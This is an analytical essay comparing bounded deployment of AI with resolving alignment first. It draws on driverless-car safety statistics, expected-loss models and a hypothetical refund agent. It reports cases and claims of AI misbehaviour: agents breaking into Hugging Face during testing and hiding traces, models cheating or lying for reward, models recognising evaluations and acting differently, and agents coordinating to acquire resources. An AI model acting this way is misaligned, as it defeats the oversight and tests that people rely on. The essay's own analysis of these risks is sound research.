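Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also emphasize deployment, though they do not expect superintelligence. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. They say that much of the testing of models before release, and attempts to regulate models by the computing power used to train them, stem from the mistaken belief that safety is a property of the model.

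For example, a shop and a fraudster could both ask a model for a polite email asking a customer to confirm a delivery address, and the text would be the same. The model can't tell them apart, but a bank or an email provider might have the information to do so.

The blog post *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the extreme example of a system whose only possible outputs are "HotDog" and "Not HotDog". Whatever the model inside is capable of, the system can only label a picture, which makes it very safe but useful to few people. Most of the dispute is about systems with a much larger action space.

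*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule is unhelpful. This seems right for the refund agent, since its refund cap belongs in the payment software, while its honesty towards customers depends mostly on the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan later placed their view in a wider theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk, and argues that drastic measures based on fear of superintelligence would make things much worse. It calls AI "normal" while allowing for effects as large as those of the industrial revolution. In the keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan describes four stages: models improve, companies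 turn them into products, a few people adopt the products, and organisations then restructure their work, which takes decades. Factories needed about 40 years to reorganise around electricity, because owners gained little from simply replacing the steam engine, and the gains came from new layouts, training and labour laws.

If AI follows this pattern, people will have time to find and limit dangerous uses. The AI Futures Project disputes the premise in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible.

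After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise during development and evaluation, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. Both admissions matter for bounded deployment, because a deployment scope applies only once deployment starts, and only if somebody enforces it.

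They still think the incidents support their view that AI danger will grow gradually, because the agents became notorious while they were bad at hiding their traces and far from able to cause serious harm. This is reasonable evidence about those agents, but any agents that hid their traces well would be missing from the record.

### Whether a capable system would respect its limits

MIRI's case for resolving alignment first has five steps, which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, set out as follows:

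1. AI capabilities will not stop at the human level.
2. Artificial superintelligence is very likely to behave as if it has goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.
5. A sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe.

Bensinger and colleagues support the first step with the game of Go, where AI went within a year from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. The example supports that step well but barely supports the others, since Aguirre can use the same family of programs as an example of a controllable tool. The second step matters more to the case against bounded deployment, because a system that is good at reaching goals is also good at getting past obstacles, including the limits of its deployment scope.

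The third step is the most disputed. Recent evidence for it comes from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he says current training produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks no available fix is dependable yet, and puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can.

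That number is a judgement, and cheating on a test is very different from overthrowing a government. But Christiano's evidence weakens the hopeful assumption that ordinary training will remove bad behaviour as developers find it. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, also include the summer's agents among the developments since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on the subject. They describe groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

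Testing a model before trusting it helps only if aligned and misaligned models behave differently in the tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned. An aligned model would pass the safety tests 99% of the time, and a misaligned one only 20% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 2%. But if a misaligned model can recognise the tests and behaves well in them, so that it passes 95% of the time, the chance after a pass is still 9.6%, and the tests have provided almost no information.

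According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic found that its models sometimes recognised an evaluation and changed their behaviour, and may do so more often than researchers can detect. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist had raised a similar worry, that a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might publish a document much like Anthropic's safety document for Claude 4 Opus. Nostalgebraist doubted that Claude 4 Opus was deceptive, but the document was only a small part of the reason.

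One reply from people who favour bounded systems is to use limits that don't need the model's cooperation, like those in the payment software. Such limits work for money and hot dogs, but less well when the product is advice, code or a drug design, because people will act on the output without fully understanding it.

Mateusz's approach is instead to keep the system too weak in certain respects to get around its limits. Much of the evidence that this is possible is from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 model could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly, and it was worse than an older model at some language tasks. Mateusz took this to mean that general knowledge doesn't automatically bring every other ability, but warned that the gaps might close. A year later, as Yudkowsky and colleagues put it, Anthropic had "stumbled upon" the hacking ability of a nation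 state in its model Mythos. Uneven abilities offer little reassurance if a developer learns of the dangerous ones only after building the model.

Developers would therefore have to produce the gaps deliberately, and experiments on narrowing models can show how well that works. One reader of the proposal commented that, with current understanding, it seems hard to get excellent reasoning in one domain without also getting general reasoning. AlphaFold is a counterexample, but its developers trained it on one task from the start. The objection is more serious for the refund agent, because its model can already do many other things.

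### Why tools become agents

Yudkowsky and the essayist Gwern raised a different objection to Karnofsky's proposal, that tools will not stay tools. Mateusz divides their objections into three problems. The first is that an agent is often more useful, so the people in charge will be tempted to let the system act. The second is that "tool" is a vague word, so they can follow the wording of the rule while abandoning its purpose. The third is that a capable enough system has a reason to become more like an agent if acting in the world helps with its task.

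The refund agent could illustrate all three arguments. As a tool, it would recommend a refund and an employee would pay it. The retailer would soon notice that the employee agrees with nearly every recommendation and costs more than the software. It might then eliminate the job, or keep the employee and set a target of one approval every three seconds. In the second case, the system would still be called a tool, but the employee would have almost no time to check its recommendations. Even before either change, the agent's summaries would influence what the employee approves.

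The market has largely confirmed the first problem. Yudkowsky and colleagues date the rise of AI agents to 2025, when programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI Codex began to automate software tasks that took people hours. This counts against Karnofsky's expectation of where AI development would end up. It doesn't show that software turns itself into an agent, because companies made a business decision to build these agents.

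To address these problems, Mateusz would allow agents but confine them to a domain. A company allowed to have an agent for drug discovery has less reason to break the rules than one allowed only a chatbot. The limits of the domain still have to be defined, however, and "medical research" may be as vague as "tool". Mateusz says only that Bounded AI reduces these problems to a large extent. Aguirre would rely more on law, and predicts that companies unable to build ever larger general models would put their money into better and more specialised ones.

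### Fields where the useful skill is the dangerous one

In some fields, restricting AI to a chosen domain does not separate the benefits from the harm. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk if the capabilities that bring great benefits are hard to separate from those that could cause unacceptable damage. The examples include medical research, psychotherapy and software for life-critical systems. Systems that could do a lot of both good and damage will attract optimists, while few people would buy a system that could do damage and little good.

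In the proposal's own example, a coding agent must be skilled at writing software but unable to insert deliberate weaknesses. A programmer who knows how to fix a security hole usually knows how to create one, so it is hard to see how a developer could train one ability and remove the other.

Mythos is the clearest real case. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, and a defender needs much the same skill as an attacker. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Mythos* that Anthropic at first gave the model only to organisations that could use it to repair important software. Anthropic therefore bounded the scope by restricting who could use the model, while leaving its capability unchanged.

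Limiting users can work where limiting capabilities can't, but it has drawbacks. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei describes the filters that stop people from using Anthropic's models to make biological weapons. To catch nearly all dangerous requests, the filters must also block many harmless ones, and Amodei says that biologists joke about how restrictive they are. Aguirre points out that the approach also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Once a company releases a model for anyone to modify, users can probably remove its safeguards.

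AI safety research may be the hardest field for bounded AI. Karnofsky hoped in 2012 that a powerful AI tool would help people solve the alignment problem. Mateusz excludes automating alignment research from Bounded AI, except for subtasks that people can reliably check, because nobody understands the field well enough to say what limit on the AI's effects would be safe. If Mateusz is right, a world that relied only on bounded systems would get less help from AI with alignment, the problem that makes the bounds necessary, so resolving it first would take longer.

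### Competitors without limits

Limits also cost money, and a competitor who doesn't accept them may take the market. According to Amodei's statement, Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. He estimates that the delay probably used up a significant part of a several-month lead, and says that rivals sometimes win customers by advertising looser biology filters. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company's sacrifices, but the dates and the complaint about rivals are fairly specific.

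Anthropic's policies have moved in the direction the objection predicts. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was answering, charged that the third version of the company's safety policy had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it would like every company to have to do. Amodei's broader defence is that a company at the frontier is much more effective at raising standards across the industry. That may be true, but it also gives the company a reason to stay at the frontier whatever the standards turn out to be.

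Competition is an even bigger problem for the resolve-first position, because a developer that waits for a solution to alignment may have nothing to sell, while one that accepts a narrow scope still has a product. Mateusz hopes that profitable bounded systems would make the race to AGI less attractive. A reader objected that persuading the leading companies wouldn't be enough, since many others will eventually be able to build powerful AI.

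In reply to the version of the argument about nations, Aguirre argues that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the winner of a race between the United States and China gains nothing, because the race decides only "which nation superintelligence gets first". Aguirre wants governments to fund secure and controllable systems instead, and adds that people who wait for safe AGI can still enjoy its benefits later. But a government that thinks it or its rival has a fair chance of controlling the system will still see a reason to race. Aguirre's reply also doesn't apply to biology filters, where a competitor that goes without them does win customers, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone.

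### The dangerous valley

Even without competitors, a developer may deploy a system too early, because the developer receives much of the benefit and bears only part of the risk. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, show how safety work can make this worse. Developers don't release a very unsafe system, since even a selfish developer would lose by releasing it, and a very safe system does little harm. Safety work can move a very unsafe system into a "dangerous valley" between these two, where the system is safe enough for the developer to profit from it but still too risky for society.

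In a hypothetical example, suppose that a developer would gain $1 billion from deploying a system but would lose its entire value of $10 billion in a catastrophe. The developer deploys if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. Society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $5 billion from deployment and lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe, so deployment is worthwhile for society only if the chance is below 0.5%.

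| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's choice | Expected result for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Keep the system back | 0 |
| 2% | Deploy | A loss of $15 billion |
| 0.1% | Deploy | A gain of $4 billion |

If safety researchers reduce the chance from 30% to 2%, the system becomes fifteen times safer, but society ends up $15 billion worse off. If they continue to 0.1%, everyone gains. Partial fixes are therefore harmful only if a developer can deploy the system as soon as doing so is in the developer's own interest.

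Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a regulator block such a deployment, and limits on how many companies can make the decision alone, though they acknowledge that these limits could concentrate power. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, which would also discourage such deployments. If the developer in the example stood to lose $200 billion, it would deploy only if the risk were below 0.5%, the same threshold as for society. But a company worth $10 billion cannot pay $200 billion, so liability would need insurance or some other backing.

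The valley is often used as an argument for waiting, but it can also support deployment in a strict scope that limits the size of the worst loss. Suppose that tight limits reduce the total gain to $2 billion and cap the loss at $10 billion. At a 2% chance of the worst case, the expected loss is $0.2 billion, so society gains on balance, and a developer that must pay for the damage now bears the whole risk. A looser scope that makes the trillion-dollar catastrophe less likely but no smaller could lead into the valley.

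Guest and colleagues also warn that developers can enter the valley without knowing it, because safety work can create a false sense of security. In 2023 Microsoft released Sydney, a Bing chatbot that was obviously misaligned. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft had not used existing techniques to fix it. The chatbot did little harm and alerted many people to the problem, while those techniques might not have worked on more capable systems.

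### Low risk because of limited capabilities

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on its models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed that part of the report.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. They based this best guess mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight and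 based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

The conclusion is reassuring for people who favour bounded deployment, but it rests on the model's limited capabilities, so it holds only until the model improves. The proof about the payment software, by contrast, holds for any model. Anyone who relies on the argument from limited capabilities has to make it again for each new model and eventually replace it with restrictions on what the system can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, so there may be little warning.

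The review also gives some support to the case for resolving AI's limitations first. It suggests that alignment training is not the main reason the risk is low, which is close to what MIRI has been saying. But it gives no reason to withdraw the models it covers, and it doesn't show that more capable models will have the wrong goals. It best supports requiring developers of future systems to have another convincing reason to believe a system is safe before they can no longer rely on its limited capability.

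How soon that will be depends on the pace of progress. In November 2026 METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic, measured on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, which then redacted the most important evidence. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If dangerous capabilities are growing at the same doubled rate, a safety argument that would have lasted two years will last about one.

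This also matters for the view of AI as a normal technology, which Narayanan says holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that repeatedly improves itself. A doubling of speed is not clearly a discontinuity, but the process behind it could produce one. The decades that organisations need to adapt may also offer less protection than they seem to, because Anthropic and OpenAI use their newest models internally first, and a dangerous model could do harm before it had any customers.

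## Calculations of testing, expected loss and delay

A claim that a bounded system is safe usually includes a number, such as an error rate or a maximum monthly loss. A stricter number takes more testing to support, so people may have to wait longer for the system.

### Failure-free tests

Suppose the retailer tests the refund agent on 300 cases and finds no errors. The agent may still make errors, because an agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 would pass the same test about three times in four. The test is useful for setting an upper limit on the error rate, above which a clean result would be surprising.

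If each case goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − p)^n. By convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest error rate that fits a clean test then follows in three steps:

1. Set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

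Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the retailer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. To claim less than one error in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean cases. The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above the limit would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular agent is good enough is a different figure, because it also depends on what the retailer had reason to believe before the test.

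*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. If one death occurred, the same method would require about 435 million miles.

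Other claims need far more driving, and less serious events need far less:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, after a test with no such events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
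| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row is so demanding because an estimate accurate to within 20% requires about 96 events, and 96 deaths take a very long time to occur at human drivers' fatality rate. The third row assumes the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Safer cars are harder to measure precisely because they produce fewer events.

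Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate, before self-driving cars went on sale, that they rarely cause deaths. Fleets have grown since then, and Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) puts the driverless taxi company Waymo at more than 220 million miles. But Waymo had to deploy its cars to drive that far. A rule that requires statistical proof before deployment that failures are very rare is therefore hard to meet, because often only deployment can supply enough cases.

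Developers can test less if they also use other evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) revisits RAND's problem and combines road testing with evidence from design and verification. As a simplified example, suppose a careful review leaves the retailer 90% confident that the agent errs once in 10,000 cases, and the only other possible rate is once in 1,000. After 3,000 clean cases, the retailer's confidence rises to about 99%. Under the rule of three, supporting the lower rate by testing alone would take 30,000 clean cases.

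The saving comes partly from the review, so a poor review makes the answer wrong, and partly from the assumption that only two error rates are possible. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method in the 2020 paper, avoids that assumption. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the least favourable conclusion consistent with them.

Engineers in older industries already rely on more than good test results. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests. They criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on finding no problem in a finished model.

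### Conditions that the tests leave out

The rule of three applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the refund agent handles 3,000 test cases without an error, which suggests an error rate below 0.1%, but only 30 of those cases are gifts, where the person returning the item isn't the person who paid. For gifts alone, the upper limit is 3/30, or about 10%. If gifts make up 40% of requests in the week after Christmas, the overall error rate could reach about 4% that week without contradicting the test. The rule gives no limit for kinds of requests that never appeared in the test.

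A narrow scope leaves fewer conditions to test. Suppose ten features of a request matter and each can take three values. That gives 59,049 combinations, and testing each one with 300 clean cases would take almost 18 million tests. If the scope fixes seven of the features, 27 combinations remain and 8,100 tests are enough. Few developers would test every combination separately, but each feature the scope fixes cuts the number of combinations to a third.

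Dividing a record by condition also leaves less data for each condition. Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by people whose relatives were killed or seriously injured in traffic, proposed in June 2026 that driverless cars be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average and never worse in any single operational design domain. Changing Lanes, whose writer contributed to the proposal, supports the rule but considers its second half hard to check. For example, if 2% of Waymo's 220 million miles were in one domain, Waymo would have driven 4.4 million miles there. Zero deaths over that distance would show only that the domain's death rate was below 68 per 100 million miles, which is about sixty times the human rate. Zero reported injuries would be much more informative, since human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Changing Lanes therefore suggests judging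 each domain by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and unlawful driving.

The human benchmark also has to match the domain. Kalra and Paddock used the average for all American driving because they were considering cars that can drive anywhere. They noted that a car limited to certain conditions needs a different comparison. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* objects to comparing a new robotaxi, driven slowly on good roads in mild weather, with a population that includes drunk drivers and cars more than 20 years old.

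These calculations assume that the written description of the domain is complete. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) argues that it often isn't. Experts can usually list the relevant conditions and their ranges, such as an aircraft's altitude. They find it much harder to describe how the conditions affect each other, as when a safe landing speed depends on weather and visibility. According to the paper, some of these links are almost impossible to define in advance. A system may therefore encounter a combination of conditions that nobody tested, even though each condition is within its permitted range.

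Christensen and colleagues instead build the description from recorded data. Each recorded situation becomes a point, and a new situation counts as inside the domain only if it is close enough to the existing points. This stops a system from treating an untested combination as familiar just because each part is familiar. But the method compares only recorded, numerical quantities. Distance is easy to define for altitudes but harder for receipts, since a forged receipt may look almost identical to a real one.

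Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, see a deeper problem: a model doesn't divide up the world as people do. They show an image-recognition model labelling street art on a building as a bus. An expert who lists rain and fog as difficult conditions would probably not think to list murals. Ryan and McDermid argue that testing against a human description can create false confidence, and that more training data will at best fill a few gaps. They propose examining the model itself to find the conditions it can handle, though they are unsure how feasible this is.

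The detail in the records also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that decides whether to interrupt a car's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by not braking when there is. In the paper's example, it makes 50,000 decisions under one set of conditions, with two failures of each kind. A log that records only "four failures" doesn't show how many were missed dangers. The paper proves that even a cautious use of such a log can make software look dangerously better than it is. The retailer would have a similar problem if it counted wrong decisions without recording whether the agent had paid a fraudster or refused an honest customer.

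Finally, the rule of three assumes that conditions stay the same after the test. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts that this assumption is normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful, because evidence that is too weak even when nothing changes is certainly too weak in practice. The rule is therefore better for showing that a claim is exaggerated than for confirming a modest one.

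### Errors over many steps

Testing single steps can also give a misleading estimate of how often a whole task succeeds. If a task succeeds only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
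| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

*From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) uses this formula to argue for evaluating agents on whole tasks and placing human checkpoints along the way. The formula also gives operators a reason to limit how many steps an agent takes between checkpoints.

Correlation between errors can make a task's success rate higher than p^n, although Alenezi treats p^n as an upper bound because errors in real agents are often correlated and can cascade. Suppose that one refund request in 100 contains a garbled order number that makes every step fail, while all steps succeed on the other 99. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time, and so does a task of 100 steps. If instead every request fails at exactly one of its 100 steps, and is equally likely to fail at any of them, each step still succeeds 99% of the time, but no task does. A per-step success rate of 99% is therefore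 compatible with anything from 0% to 99% on the whole task.

The formula also leaves out recovery. Suppose the agent notices 90% of its failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same 99% chance of success. Its chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. This works only if the failed step did no lasting damage. For example, an agent can look up an order again, but it can't take back a payment that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Long tasks are therefore less risky when few steps are irreversible and a person or a program checks each of those steps first.

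### Expected loss with and without a cap

The harm from an error matters as much as how often it happens. Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month and wrongly pays out in 1% of them on average. If each refund is capped at $50, the expected loss is at most $5,000 a month, though a month with 120 errors could cost $6,000. If the agent got every case wrong, the loss could reach $500,000 unless the permission layer also enforced its daily limit.

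Suppose the retailer removes the cap, and one case in 10,000 costs it $100,000, perhaps because the agent enters a six-digit order number as the amount. On average, this happens once a month, so the expected loss is $100,000 a month. Such errors are 100 times rarer than the ordinary ones but cost 20 times as much in total.

The error is also hard to detect in advance. A pilot of 300 cases would miss it 97% of the time, and even at full volume, more than a third of months would pass without one. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 30,000 cases without an error to rule out a rate this high. If errors do occur at this rate, handling that many cases without a cap means an expected loss of $300,000.

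With the cap in place, the retailer can run the same test cheaply. The payment software rejects the $100,000 request and passes it to an employee, who learns of the error before any money leaves. This is a strong argument for using bounded deployment to gather evidence. But it depends on the agent behaving the same way with and without the cap, and a misaligned agent may not.

### Srivastava's loss test

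Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, turns this kind of calculation into a procedure for companies. Like Khlaaf, Srivastava would assess each use separately and at a particular scope, so an agent that only recommends refunds needs different evidence from one that issues them. The company first decides what a trial may do, then whether the trial is worth its cost, and finally whether to expand. Expansion requires both acceptable risk and evidence of value at the new scope, so a high expected profit can't make up for a failed risk test.

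The yearly expected loss is

N × q × (1 − d) × l

where N is the number of actions a year, q is the share that are unsafe, d is the share of unsafe actions that the controls stop in time, and l is the loss from each one that gets through. In Srivastava's refund scenario, 1% of actions are unsafe, each costs $200 if it gets through, and the company will accept an expected loss of $300,000 a year. A pilot with 300 cases a day would lose $219,000 a year with no controls at all, so it passes. At the planned 1,644 cases a day the loss would be about $1.2 million, and the controls would have to stop 75% of unsafe actions. The company's reviewers catch 85% of the unsafe cases they see, but they can check only 600 cases a day, so they would stop just 31%. A successful pilot therefore says little about whether the controls can cope with expansion.

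Srivastava then compares several designs, including these:

| Design | Expected loss a year | Net value a year | Within the $300,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated checks that pass suspicious cases to a person, 1,644 cases a day | $333,033 | $2,009,787 | No |
| The same checks, 1,400 cases a day | $283,605 | $1,711,497 | Yes |
| The same checks, 1,644 cases a day, with a $100 limit on each refund | $166,517 | $1,576,244 | Yes |
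| A person approves every case, 600 cases a day | $65,700 | −$21,900 | Yes |

The most valuable design fails the test by 11%. Reducing the volume makes it pass but lowers its net value by about 15%, while the $100 limit lowers it by about 22%. Requiring approval of every case is the safest of the four designs but loses money. A reviewed case saves $2.00 on average and costs $1.80 to review, and the 20 cents left doesn't cover the remaining 30 cents of expected loss.

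The company could also keep the full scope and improve the technology. The most valuable design would meet the limit if the automated checks caught a little over 88% of unsafe cases instead of 85%. In this example, the company can start with a smaller scope, which also meets the limit, while it works on improving the system.

All the data are synthetic, and Srivastava says that real organisations would have to validate the thresholds. The result is also sensitive to the inputs. If each unsafe action cost $100 instead of $200, the most valuable design would pass without any change. The row with the $100 limit is calculated as if the limit halved the loss per unsafe action without changing the number of unsafe actions, but a fraudster might respond by sending more requests. The example shows that the rankings by value and by risk can differ, but not how often they do.

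Srivastava's rules for evidence are probably more useful than the dollar figures. Under these rules, a control counts only if the company has tested it with live, deliberately planted unsafe cases at the proposed scope. If the control catches all 59 of 59 planted cases, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that it stops at least 95% of such cases. Waiting for 59 natural cases would take far longer. If they occur in 1% of actions, the company would need 7,211 actions for a 95% chance of seeing that many. However, planted cases test only the tricks that the testers thought of.

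### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Anyone who argues for resolving AI's limitations first has to account for what people lose while they wait. The best-known estimate of that loss is for driverless cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

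RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 scenarios they examined:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| First sales | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first sale, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| When the cars are about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
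| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early sales saved more lives in most scenarios over the short term and in all of them over the long term. The researchers argued that early sales speed up improvement because the cars learn by driving. But in these two scenarios, early sales make the cars nearly perfect only five years sooner. Most of the difference in lives saved probably comes from starting to replace human drivers 20 years earlier.

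The model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) calculates deaths from its users' assumptions about how quickly automated vehicles will spread and improve, and about other factors such as growth in travel and the safety of ordinary cars. It doesn't predict adoption or improvement. Agreement across 500 scenarios is good evidence that the conclusion doesn't depend on one lucky choice of assumptions, but it can't rule out a possibility that none of the scenarios includes.

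Kalra thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, but she did not conclude that it was 10%. She warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

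RAND's two studies also conflict. A regulator who wants to admit cars that are 10% safer than human drivers must be able to identify them. Over 275 million miles, such cars would cause 2.7 deaths on average and have only a 7% chance of passing the failure-free test, compared with 74% for cars that are 90% safer. A test strict enough to keep out cars worse than human drivers would therefore also keep out nearly all the slightly safer cars that should be on the road according to the second study. The regulator would have to accept weaker proof or find another kind of evidence.

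Staged deployment avoids some of this conflict. According to Changing Lanes, Families for Safe Streets would allow supervised pilots at lower thresholds, such as two or four times safer than human drivers, and require ten times only for full commercial use. Bishop and colleagues, as described by Salako and Muhammad, propose limiting a fleet's exposure at first and expanding it as the fleet accumulates safe driving. Waymo's reported record of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities also suggests that cars can improve substantially while operating only in selected places. If so, a society can get much of the learning that RAND attributed to early sales without selling everyone cars that are barely safer than human drivers.

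### Waiting when the harm is irreversible

In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre reaches the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. He argues that waiting has an "enormous asymmetric benefit", since almost everyone would still get the rewards later, while a disaster could end everything. He accepts that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost". People who die during the delay would miss the rewards, so the strength of the argument depends on how many of them there are.

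A simple inequality makes the comparison explicit. Waiting is worthwhile if

reduction in the chance of disaster × loss in a disaster > yearly benefit of the system × years of delay

Suppose a disaster would kill all 8 billion people, and a safe superintelligence would save a million lives a year. A ten-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths that the system would have prevented, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than 0.125 percentage points. If the system would save 30 million lives a year, about half of all deaths, the delay must reduce the chance by more than 3.75 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a delay for a much smaller reduction.

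Someone who thinks the danger is 20% and that a decade of research would halve it should therefore wait under either assumption. But the reduction is the hardest quantity to estimate. If alignment has no general solution, as Großmann suspects, ten years of research may reduce the risk very little, and people would have gone without the benefits for almost no gain. The delay would also achieve little if a less careful developer built the system in the meantime. Aguirre's argument is strongest if waiting is possible and would reduce the risk.

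The inequality also explains why RAND and Aguirre can both be right. A regulator can reverse a decision to allow driverless cars by taking them off the road after a bad year, although crashes are irreversible for their victims. The cars' failures are frequent enough to study and small enough for society to survive, and developers can use them to make the cars safer. Relying on human drivers is also deadly, since they killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. But if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody able to withdraw it or learn from the mistake.

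Testing by use does not work for a potentially catastrophic system. If people ran one for ten years without a disaster, they could say with 95% confidence only that the yearly chance of disaster was below about 26%. They would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to lower that limit to one in 1,000. Supporters of deployment would need another argument, such as a proof about what the system can reach or strong evidence that it lacks dangerous abilities. The same reasoning favours early use of the refund agent with its cap, because the shop can afford the errors and will learn from them.

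### The value lost by staying narrow

A society that uses only bounded systems also gives something up, even if it deploys them without delay. Aguirre thinks it "may lose surprisingly little". People have barely begun to use the abilities of existing systems, and some of the most capable ones, such as those for scientific prediction, are already narrow. Aguirre would rather give biologists and chemists better tools than replace them with a data centre full of artificial experts.

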